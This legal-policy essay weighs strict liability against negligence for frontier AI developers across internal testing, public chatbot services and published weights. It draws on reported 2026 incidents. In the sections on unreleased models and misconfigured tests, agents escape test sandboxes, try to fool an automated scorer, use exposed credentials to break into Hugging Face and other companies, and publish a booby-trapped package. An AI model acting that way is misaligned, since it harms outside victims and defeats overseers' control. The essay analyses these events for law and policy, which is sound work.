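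### What developers do with unreleased models

Much of the internal work is AI research, including writing code. According to an article that Ramakrishnan cites, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind claim that their models have contributed to their own development. Some developers are trying to build automated safety researchers.

Developers also test new models for dangerous abilities. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find hidden data. Developers usually switch off the filters that protect the commercial version to find out what the model can do without them. They therefore tell a model that may be very good at hacking to attack something, and rely on an isolated test environment, or sandbox, to keep it away from real targets.

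A liability rule that applies only on sale or release does not cover harm done during internal use or testing. Some models are never released to the public, including the one that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack in August 2026. In early July the company was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they reached it through an internal service that supplied software packages. They then found login credentials that other people had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to gain administrator-level access to parts of its network, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They also took a private file from a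 user's account and broke into an application that another company's customer was running in the cloud.

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers commercially, took part with reduced safeguards.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They were trying to fool the automated scorer into passing them, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

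METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not check the company's own report, so the public account of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand comes mostly from OpenAI. Much of that account is still believable because it reflects badly on the company.

### The misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

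| Model | What happened | Who was affected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target | That company, which lost credentials and had several hundred rows of data exposed |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a booby-trapped software package, which stayed online for about an hour | The owners of 15 systems that ran the package, including a security company whose credentials it stole and used |
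| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real | That company |

All three tests used environments built by Irregular, a startup that evaluates models for AI companies. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had made internet access available unintentionally. A fourth case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic discovered it only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

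Meta confirmed a similar incident, in which an evaluator's misconfiguration gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access and the model exploited a weakness at an undisclosed company. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also altered the company's internal systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) identifies the evaluator as Irregular and reports that an OpenAI model also compromised an outside organisation during testing there. Irregular replied that this was not a "sandbox escape".

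At least two civil suits followed the Hugging Face attack, one by a safety nonprofit and the other by California, but neither seeks compensation for the companies whose systems the agents entered. Such a claim would face an obstacle under the Restatements' activity rule, which mainly covers physical harm. The losses in these accounts were stolen data, exposed credentials and cleanup work, with no mention of injuries or broken equipment. A statute meant to cover such break-ins has to list the cost of investigating and repairing computer systems among the recoverable losses.

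### The experiment, the connection or the model

A strict liability rule limited to hacking tests would cover the activity behind most of these incidents, but OpenAI's agents had started misbehaving earlier, on ordinary training tasks. On 8 May, an agent with a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't open tried to break through the restrictions on its internet access. Later that month, agents in another research project found six exposed Hugging Face credentials and used them to create a repository on the site. Neither case was a test of hacking skills, so the rule wouldn't apply even if an agent did serious damage in the same way.

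Internet access is also a poor trigger for strict liability. In the tests at Irregular, the models had an internet connection that Anthropic didn't know about, while OpenAI's agents had no direct connection and found a way to get online themselves. If strict liability covered "running an agent with internet access", Anthropic would be liable and OpenAI could argue that it wasn't. It is hard to see why the developer whose agents broke out should be better off.

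Strict liability for "possessing" a model would cover every incident. Like the keeper of a leopard, a developer would be liable for any harm its model did, whatever it was using the model for at the time. But this rule would also decide who pays when someone steals the weights, which raises separate questions. "Running" is the better verb because stored weights do nothing until someone runs them, and somebody was running the model in each of these incidents.

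Running an unreleased frontier model fits fairly well within the test for abnormally dangerous activities in section 20 of the Restatement (Third). Few companies do it, so it isn't in common usage, and there is no criminal user whose deliberate misuse the developer could blame. The developer could still blame the victims, because the test assumes reasonable care by all actors. Anthropic reports that its models got in by basic means, such as weak passwords, so a developer could argue that the danger would largely disappear if everyone secured their computers properly. That argument is weaker for Hugging Face, where the agents also exploited flaws in the company's software. A statute can avoid the argument by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous.

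### When an outside evaluator runs the test

Anthropic supplied the models and the instructions for its tests, while Irregular supplied the environment and chose a fictional company name that turned out to belong to a real company. Each could plausibly say that the other was running the tests.

Under the common law, the victims might be able to sue both the developer and the evaluator it hired. Section 427A of the Restatement (Second) covers people who hire an independent contractor for work they know, or have reason to know, is abnormally dangerous. They are liable to the same extent as the contractor for the physical harm the work causes. A landowner can't avoid paying for blasting damage by hiring a blasting company, and a developer that hires an evaluator is in much the same position.

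A statute could make the developer alone strictly liable. The developer decides whether to run the model without its usual safeguards, can inspect the evaluator's environment before the test, and probably has more money than a startup evaluator. Holding evaluators strictly liable might also drive small ones out of business, leaving developers to test their own models. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

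But an evaluator that builds a faulty environment also needs a reason to be careful. Negligence law would still give it one, and so would a contract requiring it to reimburse the developer. The ARCH Act would void such a contract where the harm is catastrophic, and so protect careless evaluators. An exception for harm caused by the evaluator's own negligence would solve the problem.

Some evaluators, such as a university that buys access to a model, run tests the developer didn't request. If the statute covered everyone who tests a frontier model, the university would be strictly liable for harm caused by research that mainly benefits the public. Negligence would be a better standard for that case, at least while independent testers are scarce.

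### Carelessness or unavoidable risk

Hugging Face would have a strong negligence claim on the facts in OpenAI's report. On 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, the agents overloaded the package service until it failed. OpenAI then found that the agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and made some repairs. It resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warnings.

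Ramakrishnan also quotes an earlier, more general warning from a May 2026 METR report, in which AI companies admitted that their models had circumvented constraints and taken "reckless excessive measures" to complete difficult tasks. After the July disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". A developer whose test now goes wrong in the same way will find it hard to argue that the failure was unforeseeable.

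The tests at Irregular also appear to have involved failures of care. Anthropic concedes that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

In a negligence case the victims must also prove that the carelessness caused their loss. Ramakrishnan shows that courts are often lenient about this. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain type of accident more likely, and an accident of that type happens, a jury may find that the negligence caused it. A developer that ignored an alarm about escaping agents would fit this rule well.

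So negligence law would probably have been enough for the incidents of 2026. Whether it would be enough for a carefully run test is less clear. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in the package service that were previously unknown, and nobody can repair a flaw they don't know about. A careful developer would therefore use several barriers. Suppose there are three, and each fails against one agent in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that a given agent gets past all three is one in a million. But METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. With 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one gets out is

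1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 3%

per experiment. The true figure could be higher, because agents that share what they discover don't fail independently. These numbers are invented, and real barriers may be much better or worse. The calculation does show that the scale of a test matters, and that an escape doesn't always prove carelessness.

Negligence law may work even here, because a jury could find that a developer should not have run a test. Weil has argued that negligence law can't properly deal with decisions about whether to carry on an activity at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball. Lord Reid said in that case that if cricket can't be played on a ground without substantial risk, "then it should not be played there at all".

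But many dangerous tests are worth running, because the developer needs to know what its model can do before releasing it. If the test was justified and the developer took every reasonable precaution, it wasn't negligent, so a company whose network the agents wrecked would recover nothing. Strict liability would make the developer pay, which is the best argument for covering internal deployment, although we can't tell from the 2026 incidents how often a careful test goes wrong.

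### Whether developers would test less

Developers may respond to strict liability by testing less. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability gives companies a stronger reason than negligence does to avoid producing evidence of their models' dangers. Under negligence, a developer that skips a test risks looking careless if the model later hurts someone, but under pure strict liability it pays for the harm whether or not it tested.

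Supporters can reply that the developer pays only if a test harms an outsider, so the rule encourages developers to contain their tests rather than skip them. A developer that skips the tests may also release a dangerous model and face far larger claims. But this reply depends on which liability rule applies after release. If a statute imposed strict liability on testing but left public deployment to negligence, a developer could escape strict liability by releasing the model untested. A drafter who covers internal use should therefore be wary of leaving public deployment under a much weaker rule.

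The reply is weaker for investigations of past tests. The two companies that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. If Anthropic had never looked, they would probably never have sued, and under strict liability each incident it found would mean paying damages that it could have avoided by not looking. METR's investigators similarly knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and they acknowledged that this had influenced some of their decisions about editing and redaction.

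A statute could require developers to keep and review their test logs and notify anyone whose systems a model has entered. It could also exempt developers from punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, for incidents they find and promptly report themselves. Victims would still recover their losses. The exemption would have to exclude developers that knew about the danger and carried on, because they could otherwise avoid punitive damages by reporting the incident.

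### Two draft wordings

A drafter who reacted to the headlines might write:

> **Wording A.** Testing an unreleased AI model's ability to attack computer systems.

This covers the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. But "unreleased" makes liability depend on whether a model was on sale on the day of the test, even though a model with its safeguards switched off is just as dangerous the day after release as the day before. A broader wording avoids this:

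> **Wording B** covers running a frontier model for its developer's own purposes, including training, research and testing but not serving customers. It applies whether the developer runs the model or another party runs it at the developer's request, and whether or not the model is also available to the public.

| Event | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack: research model | Covered | Covered |
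| Hugging Face attack: GPT-5.6 Sol | Not covered if already released | Covered |
| Anthropic's internal research model | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and Muse Spark 1.1 | Covered only if the test came before release | Covered |
| OpenAI's earlier incidents in May | Not covered | Covered |
| An unreleased model that sells the developer's chatbots online | Not covered | Covered |
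| A university's independent test of a released model | Not covered | Not covered |

Wording B should come with a clause making the developer alone strictly liable, and a list of the losses covered: bodily injury, property damage, and the reasonable cost of investigating and repairing any computer system that the model enters without permission. With this list, ordinary office work should rarely lead to strict liability. An employee who asks the model to summarise a meeting is carrying on the covered activity, but is very unlikely to cause any of those losses.

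An employee who secretly used the model to rob a bank would not be running it for the developer's purposes, so the bank would have to prove that the developer was negligent. Staged access is harder to classify. If a developer gives a hospital early access to look for weaknesses in the hospital's own network, the hospital is arguably both a customer and a tester. The drafter should specify whether "serving customers" begins with the first outside user or only when the model goes on general sale.

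## Offering a model to the public through apps and APIs

When a developer opens a model to customers, anyone with an account can misuse it, not only the company's own staff and testers. Many people would probably choose this stage first for strict liability. The developer is the natural defendant because it offers the access and usually runs the model. The choice of defendant is less clear when other businesses build agents on an API, because they run the agents.

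### The case for covering public deployment

The risk grows with the number of users. If a model's safeguards failed for one user in ten million each week, a service with 1.2 billion weekly users would give dangerous help to 120 people a week. The failure rate is invented, and most of the 120 would do nothing terrible with the help, but even very good safeguards leave some risk at this scale.

The developer also earns money from the service, and Weil expects it to pass some of the cost of liability on to customers through higher prices. Unlike a gun maker, the developer still controls the model after selling access to it and can withdraw it.

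Public deployment is also a convenient point to require insurance. Weil proposes that developers of potentially dangerous models carry liability insurance, with larger amounts for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a model if it could neither get an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to cover the risk itself. The insurer would also judge whether the model is ready, probably more cautiously than the developer.

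### Control as an argument for negligence

A developer that can monitor and withdraw its model can also take effective precautions. If those precautions remove most of the danger, public deployment does not meet the test for strict liability in section 20, which requires a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Evidence that an accident would cause grave harm is not enough for strict liability. In the Washington gas-pipe case, Justice Pearson's concurrence rejected strict liability based only on the first two factors in section 520, the degree of risk and the gravity of the harm.

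The official comment on blasting, which Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* reproduces, also helps the developer. Blasting causes harm "essentially on its own", usually to a passive neighbour, whereas a chatbot that helps a criminal does no damage until the criminal acts. A developer that has tested its model is otherwise much like a blaster, who chooses the activity for their own benefit and almost certainly knows its dangers. The comparison works better for an agent that goes wrong without anyone misusing it.

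Weil replies that reasonable care may not be enough. In his example, OpenAI does all the standard testing before a release, but someone then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. It might have been more responsible to withhold the model until better safeguards existed, but he doubts that a court deciding a negligence claim would consider that option.

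The example seems a little too favourable to his argument. A jury that heard that the engineers had expected the safeguards to fail might well find the release careless, and Ramakrishnan's cricket case shows that negligence law can condemn an activity as a whole. But the number of users is harder for a jury to judge, because it could hardly decide that offering the model to 300 million people was reasonable and offering it to 1.2 billion was not.

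The Harvard law professor Steven Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that strict liability gives careful people a reason to do less of a dangerous activity, while negligence does not. He adds that strict liability has little benefit if the activity isn't dangerous when done carefully. Much of the case for applying it to public AI services therefore depends on how dangerous a carefully run service is, and nobody has measured that well.

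### 1.2 billion users and the common-usage test

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) referred in September to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". Earlier in the year, OpenAI had reported more than 900 million for ChatGPT and written that frontier AI was "becoming part of everyday life". A defence lawyer could use these statements as strong evidence of common usage.

A plaintiff would answer that those people only use a chatbot that OpenAI operates. Very few companies run a frontier service. If the covered activity is operating the service, the number of customers shouldn't affect whether that activity is common, just as the size of the crowd doesn't affect whether firing aerial shells is common.

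The official commentary to section 20 makes this answer less certain. It says an activity can be in common usage even if only one company carries it out, and gives electric wires and gas mains as examples because they reach most people's homes. ChatGPT is arguably similar. A court that accepted this analogy could find hosted chatbots in common usage regardless of how many companies run them.

But the people who use ChatGPT to write letters are not connected to all of OpenAI's activities. A model able to attack a power grid may be available only to a few hundred approved customers, and the popularity of an ordinary chatbot is little evidence that such a service is in common use. The common-usage defence is therefore strong against a rule that covers all public deployment, but much weaker against one that covers access to a named dangerous capability. Shavell, like Henson, would drop the common-usage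 requirement.

### One set of weights under two names

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to its *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to the public and blocks certain requests in biology, cybersecurity and other risky fields. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. All of Anthropic's enterprise customers can use it indirectly through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for weaknesses. OpenAI likewise keeps GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions from the general public.

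"Deploying the model" describes both forms of Anthropic's model, Mythos and Fable, although their risks are different. Mythos will help with more requests, but its users have been vetted. Anyone can try to trick Fable, which refuses more. It isn't obvious which form is more dangerous.

A legislature could define the covered activity by the model, meaning what the weights can do without safeguards, or by the configuration, meaning the weights together with the safeguards and access rules for a given customer. Anthropic judges that the model underlying Fable and Mythos could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. A rule about models with that ability would cover both, while a rule about configurations might cover only Mythos.

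The configuration is closer to the danger the public faces, but it is also easy to change. Nachez's *Same model, different safeguards* describes the safeguards on the previous pair of models as a layer that Anthropic applies when the model runs, separate from the weights. A developer could loosen them one day and tighten them the next, so a court would have to establish which version a particular criminal had used.

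A more serious problem with a configuration rule is that victims would lose the benefit of strict liability in just the case where they need it. If someone got past Fable's safeguards and made a weapon, Anthropic would argue that strict liability didn't apply because it had offered a model that refuses such requests. The victims would then have to show that the safeguards were too weak to count, which is close to having to prove carelessness.

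A statute should therefore define the activity by what the model can do without safeguards. Developers would still have a reason to use safeguards, because blocking more attacks leaves them with fewer victims to pay. A judge applying section 20 without a statute has less freedom to disregard safeguards, because the judge must assume reasonable care, which includes them.

Some services also use more than one model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, the service automatically passed certain risky questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus gives a harmful answer, the developer will say that the covered model didn't produce it. That seems a fair defence if the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability, but the developer should have to prove from its logs which model answered.

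### Users and bystanders

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities mainly protects people who had nothing to do with the activity. Section 24 of the Restatement (Third), quoted in *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009), denies that protection to anyone harmed as a result of approaching the activity "for the purpose of securing some benefit". The article calls this exception a "ghost" of the older defence of assumption of risk, which barred claims by people who had knowingly accepted a danger.

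A person who asks a chatbot for advice is surely seeking a benefit. A court would probably also find that typing a question counts as approaching the activity, though lawyers might dispute this because the activity takes place in a distant data centre. Most of the current suits over conversations with ChatGPT would then fall outside the activity rule, even in a state that called public deployment abnormally dangerous, and the plaintiffs would still need to rely on products liability or negligence.

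Section 24 depends on why the person came, but states may draw the line elsewhere. Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, a model jury instruction, has an optional exception based on what the person knew. It covers people who actually know of the dangers and voluntarily take part or expose themselves.

| Injured person | Section 24 | Illinois exception |
|---|---|---|
| A teenager who follows a chatbot's bad advice without knowing the risk | Probably excluded | Probably not excluded |
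| A security expert who deliberately provokes a dangerous agent and loses a computer | Probably excluded | Excluded |
| A patient whose doctor relied on a chatbot | Arguable | Probably not excluded |
| A man whose deluded brother attacks him after talking to a chatbot | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| People who fall ill after a criminal uses a model to sabotage a water plant | Not excluded | Not excluded |

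The people in the last row could still recover damages even if they used chatbots themselves, because their own use isn't what hurt them. The patient is the hardest case because she wanted the benefit of a diagnosis but may not have known that her doctor was using AI.

A statute can override section 24, and a drafter who intends that should say so clearly. Rhode Island's sponsors left users out of coverage in 2025 but included them in 2026. Covering users protects the teenager, but it also extends strict liability to a very large number of ordinary disputes over bad answers, which raises the main economic objection to it.

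### Whether models would withhold useful help

Ramakrishnan is concerned that strict liability for reasonable mistakes would discourage help with diagnosis. For example, a chatbot might suggest to a doctor or patient an illness that fits the symptoms but is wrong, and the patient might die.

He also imagines a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Developers can now influence this substantially by training on examples of good answers and writing general principles for the model's behaviour. If the developer has to pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, the model will refuse too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answer was unjustified.

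Strict liability can give a developer a reason to refuse questions even when answering them would benefit the public. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answers a million questions about a painkiller. The answers save users $5 million in illness and doctors' fees but also lead to $1 million of harm, and the developer earns $200,000. The public is $4 million better off, but a developer that is strictly liable for the harm loses $800,000, so it would do better to refuse.

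An old reply to this comes from *Powell v. Fall* (1880), cited by Ramakrishnan, in which an English judge wrote that if a dangerous machine doesn't earn enough to pay for its damage, the public is better off without it. Weil similarly argues that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. Both replies work if the benefits reach the developer as revenue, but a large part of the benefits of chatbots doesn't. Of ChatGPT's more than 1.2 billion weekly users, just over 100 million pay, according to the Chinese news site DoNews (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. Advertising brings in some revenue from the rest, but probably much less than the service is worth to them.

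Ramakrishnan adds that liability has probably caused vaccine makers to leave the market or produce too little. A developer might also stop serving consumers, some of whom are mentally ill, and sell only to businesses, where it faces fewer claims.

Shavell, like Weil, would keep strict liability and use subsidies to reward benefits to others. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions of dollars on such subsidies, so reducing developers' liability would add a second, badly targeted subsidy.

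The painkiller example shows why Ramakrishnan thinks a general subsidy wouldn't help. A developer with a $10 million research grant would keep the money whether or not its model answered, and would still save $800,000 by refusing. Only a payment of more than $800,000 for answering those questions would give it a financial reason to answer. He doubts that subsidies proportional to outside benefits would be practical even for cars. Until such a scheme exists, he thinks, courts have good reason not to impose strict liability on activities with large outside benefits.

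He concedes that negligence can also make developers too cautious, because juries make mistakes and even winning a lawsuit costs money. Judges can reduce the problem by dismissing weak claims early.

This is a persuasive argument against general strict liability. It is weaker against the activity rule, because section 24 already excludes users, and most of the people in these examples are users, such as someone who asks about a dose or consults a chatbot about their own symptoms. The objection applies in full to a statute that covers users, which is a good reason to leave their claims to products liability and negligence.

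Requests for computer code are different, because the victim of an attack is usually a stranger. Fable 5.1 lets everybody look for weaknesses in source code, which helps volunteers repair software used by millions of people who pay Anthropic nothing. Anthropic says its filters still block some harmless requests as a precaution, even without a strict liability statute. If it had to pay for every attack that began with a search for weaknesses, it would have a strong reason to block those searches too. A legislature could avoid some of this blocking by covering only attacks that the model itself carries out, but a competent criminal might then ask for the pieces of an attack one at a time and put them together.

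## Publishing model weights

Publishing a model's weights ends the developer's control over the model and lets other people fine-tune away its safeguards. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning, but Ramakrishnan writes in his 2026 article that they haven't succeeded yet and may never do so.

A developer may not know how capable a model could become after its weights are published. A little fine-tuning or extra software around the model can make it much better at a task, and people may discover the most effective methods only after release. The developer can respond by changing the safeguards if the model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights, but such a discovery about an open model makes every copy in circulation more dangerous.

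A developer that publishes weights also loses the ability to repair faults unrelated to misuse. Suppose a company learns that its model encourages suicide. If the company runs the model itself, it can retrain the model or direct suicidal users to a helpline. If it has published the weights, it can post a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

### Whether the release is the dangerous act

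The argument for covering release is that one party controls every copy of the weights until it publishes them, and after that no one can shut down all the copies.

The argument against strict liability here is that publishing weights resembles selling a gun or printing a chemistry book, because the worst harms would come from people who misuse the weights. Without a statute, a claim against the publisher over deliberate misuse would probably fail, as the claims against gun makers did.

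A plaintiff has a better case when nobody misused the model, such as when a hobbyist downloads a published agent and runs it with ordinary care, but it breaks into a clinic's network and disables equipment. The developer would argue that careful testing before release removes this kind of risk, but testing can't remove all of it if people discover some of the model's abilities only after release, when no one can recall it.

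A statute can settle the matter by naming release as the covered activity, but the drafter must then say what counts as a release. A developer might post weights behind a form that asks for a name and acceptance of a licence, or send them to 5,000 "trusted" researchers. It might publish the weights and keep the training data secret, which is why Ramakrishnan considers "open source" a loose description of many such releases. The missing data matter little for liability, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model. One possible wording is:

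> Deliberately making the weights of a frontier model available to people from whom the developer cannot reliably recover them.

This covers the form and probably the 5,000 researchers. It leaves out theft, and it should leave out a supervised delivery to a government laboratory. "The developer" should include a company that buys a finished model and publishes it. It should exclude volunteers who repost weights that are already public, and sites such as Hugging Face that host them, because otherwise thousands of people could be strictly liable for one company's decision.

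### Choi's case against special treatment

*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) argues that the liability rule should not depend on whether a model is open. It rejects the common assumption that open-source developers are immune from liability because they give their work away. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, observes that critics of open models have mostly argued about whether the models deserve the label "open source", which he thinks misses the point.

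Choi traces the supposed immunity to charitable immunity, a now discredited doctrine that protected charities from claims by people they had injured. He accepts that someone who donates a model may have generous motives and benefit society greatly, but ordinary tort law still requires donors to take care.

In a companion article on open-source software, *Tainted Source Code*, Choi compares donated code with donated food and blood. At common law, the fact that food was a gift does not affect liability. Legislatures have since created only limited safe harbours for donors. A 1996 federal statute, for example, protects people who donate food in good faith, unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm.

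This argument against immunity is convincing, but it doesn't establish strict liability. Choi concludes that donors of AI models owe due care, which is the negligence standard. The blood analogy even points away from strict liability, since most states have statutes that exempt blood suppliers from strict products liability and require patients to prove negligence. His principle that openness shouldn't determine the rule also counts against a statute that treats open releases more harshly. A drafter could reply that the reason for the harsher treatment is the loss of control, which would be just as dangerous if the developer charged for the download.

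In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) would hold open developers to the same standards as everyone else, with a narrow safe harbour for non-commercial research. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Hong Wu prefers negligence as the general rule for AI but would exempt non-commercial, fully open models to encourage their development.

### What the public gains from open weights

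Open weights allow safety research that an API usually doesn't. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model produces its answers, need to inspect and alter its internal workings. If only developers have the weights, only their employees and chosen partners can do this research.

Ramakrishnan also reports arguments about competition. Open models may keep a few large companies from controlling the most capable AI, and American ones may discourage other countries from building on China's. But a hostile government can download an American model and adapt it for its own military. Open models can also help defenders, since a hospital can run one on its own computers to look for security weaknesses in its network without showing the network plans to an AI company.

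AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that liability for misuse by strangers would discourage open releases, because a developer can't estimate how much it might have to pay. R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends liability shields that vary with risk.

The objection about withheld benefits is stronger for open weights than for a chatbot service. A company that sells access can raise its prices to cover expected claims, but a company that gives its weights away has no price to raise. Releasing them could be a bad decision for the company even if the release did far more good than harm. This is a good reason to limit any rule on open weights to models with a few very dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens, rather than apply it to every frontier model.

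### The four-month lag

Since January 2026, the best open models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

The size of the lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of judging furniture assembly from photographs. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applies to Epoch's index, the true lag is closer to eight months. The analysis also notes that benchmarks could overstate the gap, because the outside companies that host open models for testing may run them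 badly.

None of these figures measures danger directly. An open model could match a four-month-old closed model overall and still be much better or worse at attacking networks. But if dangerous capabilities lag by a similar amount, a developer that publishes a model will often be able to say that an equally capable one was already in use.

That matters because a plaintiff normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. The developer might argue that the attacker could have used a closed model instead. This argument is fairly weak, since a closed model may refuse and its developer may notice the attempt, but it has some support. In a December 2025 report that Ramakrishnan quotes, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, said it had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested. The strongest safeguards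 took longer and more sophisticated attacks to defeat.

The developer has a better argument when other open models are equally capable. Suppose one company publishes a model on 1 March that can sabotage a water plant, and a rival publishes an equally capable one on 1 July. If a criminal uses the first model in May, its release made the attack possible. If he uses it in September, the first company will say that its release made no difference, because he could have used the rival's model instead. If he had used the rival's model, the rival could have made the same argument about the first. The victims might then recover damages from neither company, much as Geistfeld feared with gun dealers.

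A statute can prevent this by making a developer liable whenever an attacker used its model, regardless of what else was available. This rule is fair to victims, but the tenth company to publish a comparable model could have to pay for a whole catastrophe even though it added very little danger. A legislature could accept that, or it could reduce a late publisher's share and have the other publishers make up the difference.

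### Proving which model the attacker used

That statute would still require victims to identify the model. The developer's logs may show who asked for what through an API, but the developer has no such record for a downloaded model. Ramakrishnan argues that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish weights, because the riskier form of release is also the one where victims will find it hardest to prove their case.

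He thinks strict liability makes the problem worse. These invented figures show how:

| | API access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $100 million | $200 million |
| Chance that victims can prove which model caused it | 90% | 20% |
| Expected payments under strict liability | $90 million | $40 million |
| Expected payments under negligence, if juries find only publication careless | $0 | $40 million |

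In this example, publishing the weights does twice as much harm as the safer route, but under strict liability it saves the developer $50 million. Under negligence, publishing costs the developer $40 million more than the safer route, because a developer that chooses the safer route has taken reasonable care and owes nothing. Strict liability would stop favouring publication only if victims could prove their case at least 45 per cent of the time.

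The advantage of negligence depends on juries calling publication careless. If they think the benefits to research justify publication, the developer pays nothing either way, and the last row no longer favours the API. Ramakrishnan slightly overstates the contrast when he writes that strict liability contains no opposing incentive, because, as he says a page earlier, evidence of serious fault can lead to punitive damages under either rule.

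Proof will sometimes be easier. When the police arrest an attacker, they may find the weights and his conversations with the model on his computer. If a teenager harms himself after talking to a downloaded chatbot, his family probably has the computer he used. Proof is hardest when the attacker is unknown or abroad, which is common in attacks on computer networks.

Ramakrishnan's second worry, which he admits is speculative, is that causation may be harder to prove under strict liability than under negligence. Courts are more lenient on causation when the defendant was careless. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain decided not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. No one could show that a search would have saved him, yet the appeals court required full damages. In a strict liability case the plaintiff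 need not prove carelessness, so the judge may hear less about it and be less lenient. Victims could avoid this by pleading negligence as well.

### Presumptions, market shares and a fund

The simplest remedy is for the court to presume that the attacker used the defendant's published model, once victims show that the attacker probably used an AI model and that the defendant's model could do what the attacker did. The defendant would then have to prove otherwise. But the defendant has no logs either, so it rarely could. It would end up paying for attacks that criminals carried out with other developers' models, and victims would sue the richest publisher.

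The presumption would be fairer if victims also had to show some trace pointing to the defendant's model, such as code with errors typical of that model. They could still win with less evidence than the usual standard requires.

Market-share liability is another possibility. Ramakrishnan cites *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which concerned DES, a drug that pregnant women took and that caused cancer in some of their daughters decades later. The daughters couldn't find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The California Supreme Court let them sue manufacturers that together had a substantial share of the market, and each was liable for damages in proportion to its share unless it showed that it hadn't made those pills.

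Dividing liability by market share worked for the drug DES because the companies used the same formula and sales were a reasonable measure of the risk each had created. Models differ much more. Suppose three published models can attack a power grid, and they have 6 million, 3 million and 1 million downloads. Dividing liability by downloads would make the first developer pay 60 per cent of the damage. But nearly all of its downloads may come from office workers, while criminals may prefer the third model because its safeguards are the easiest to remove.

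Errors of that kind might even out over thousands of similar injuries, as they may have done with DES, but they can't over a single attack that causes $10 billion of damage. If the second developer is a foreign company beyond the court's reach, the victims also can't recover its 30 per cent. Dividing liability by market share could therefore plausibly work for widespread small frauds, but it would work poorly for a catastrophe.

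A legislature could instead require developers that publish covered models to pay into a compensation fund. Victims would have to show only that an attacker had used a published model, not which one. Developers would have a weaker incentive to prevent harm, because their contributions would depend on a formula and not on the harm their own models had done. The formula could set higher contributions for more dangerous models, provided that someone tests them.

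### Harm larger than the developer's assets

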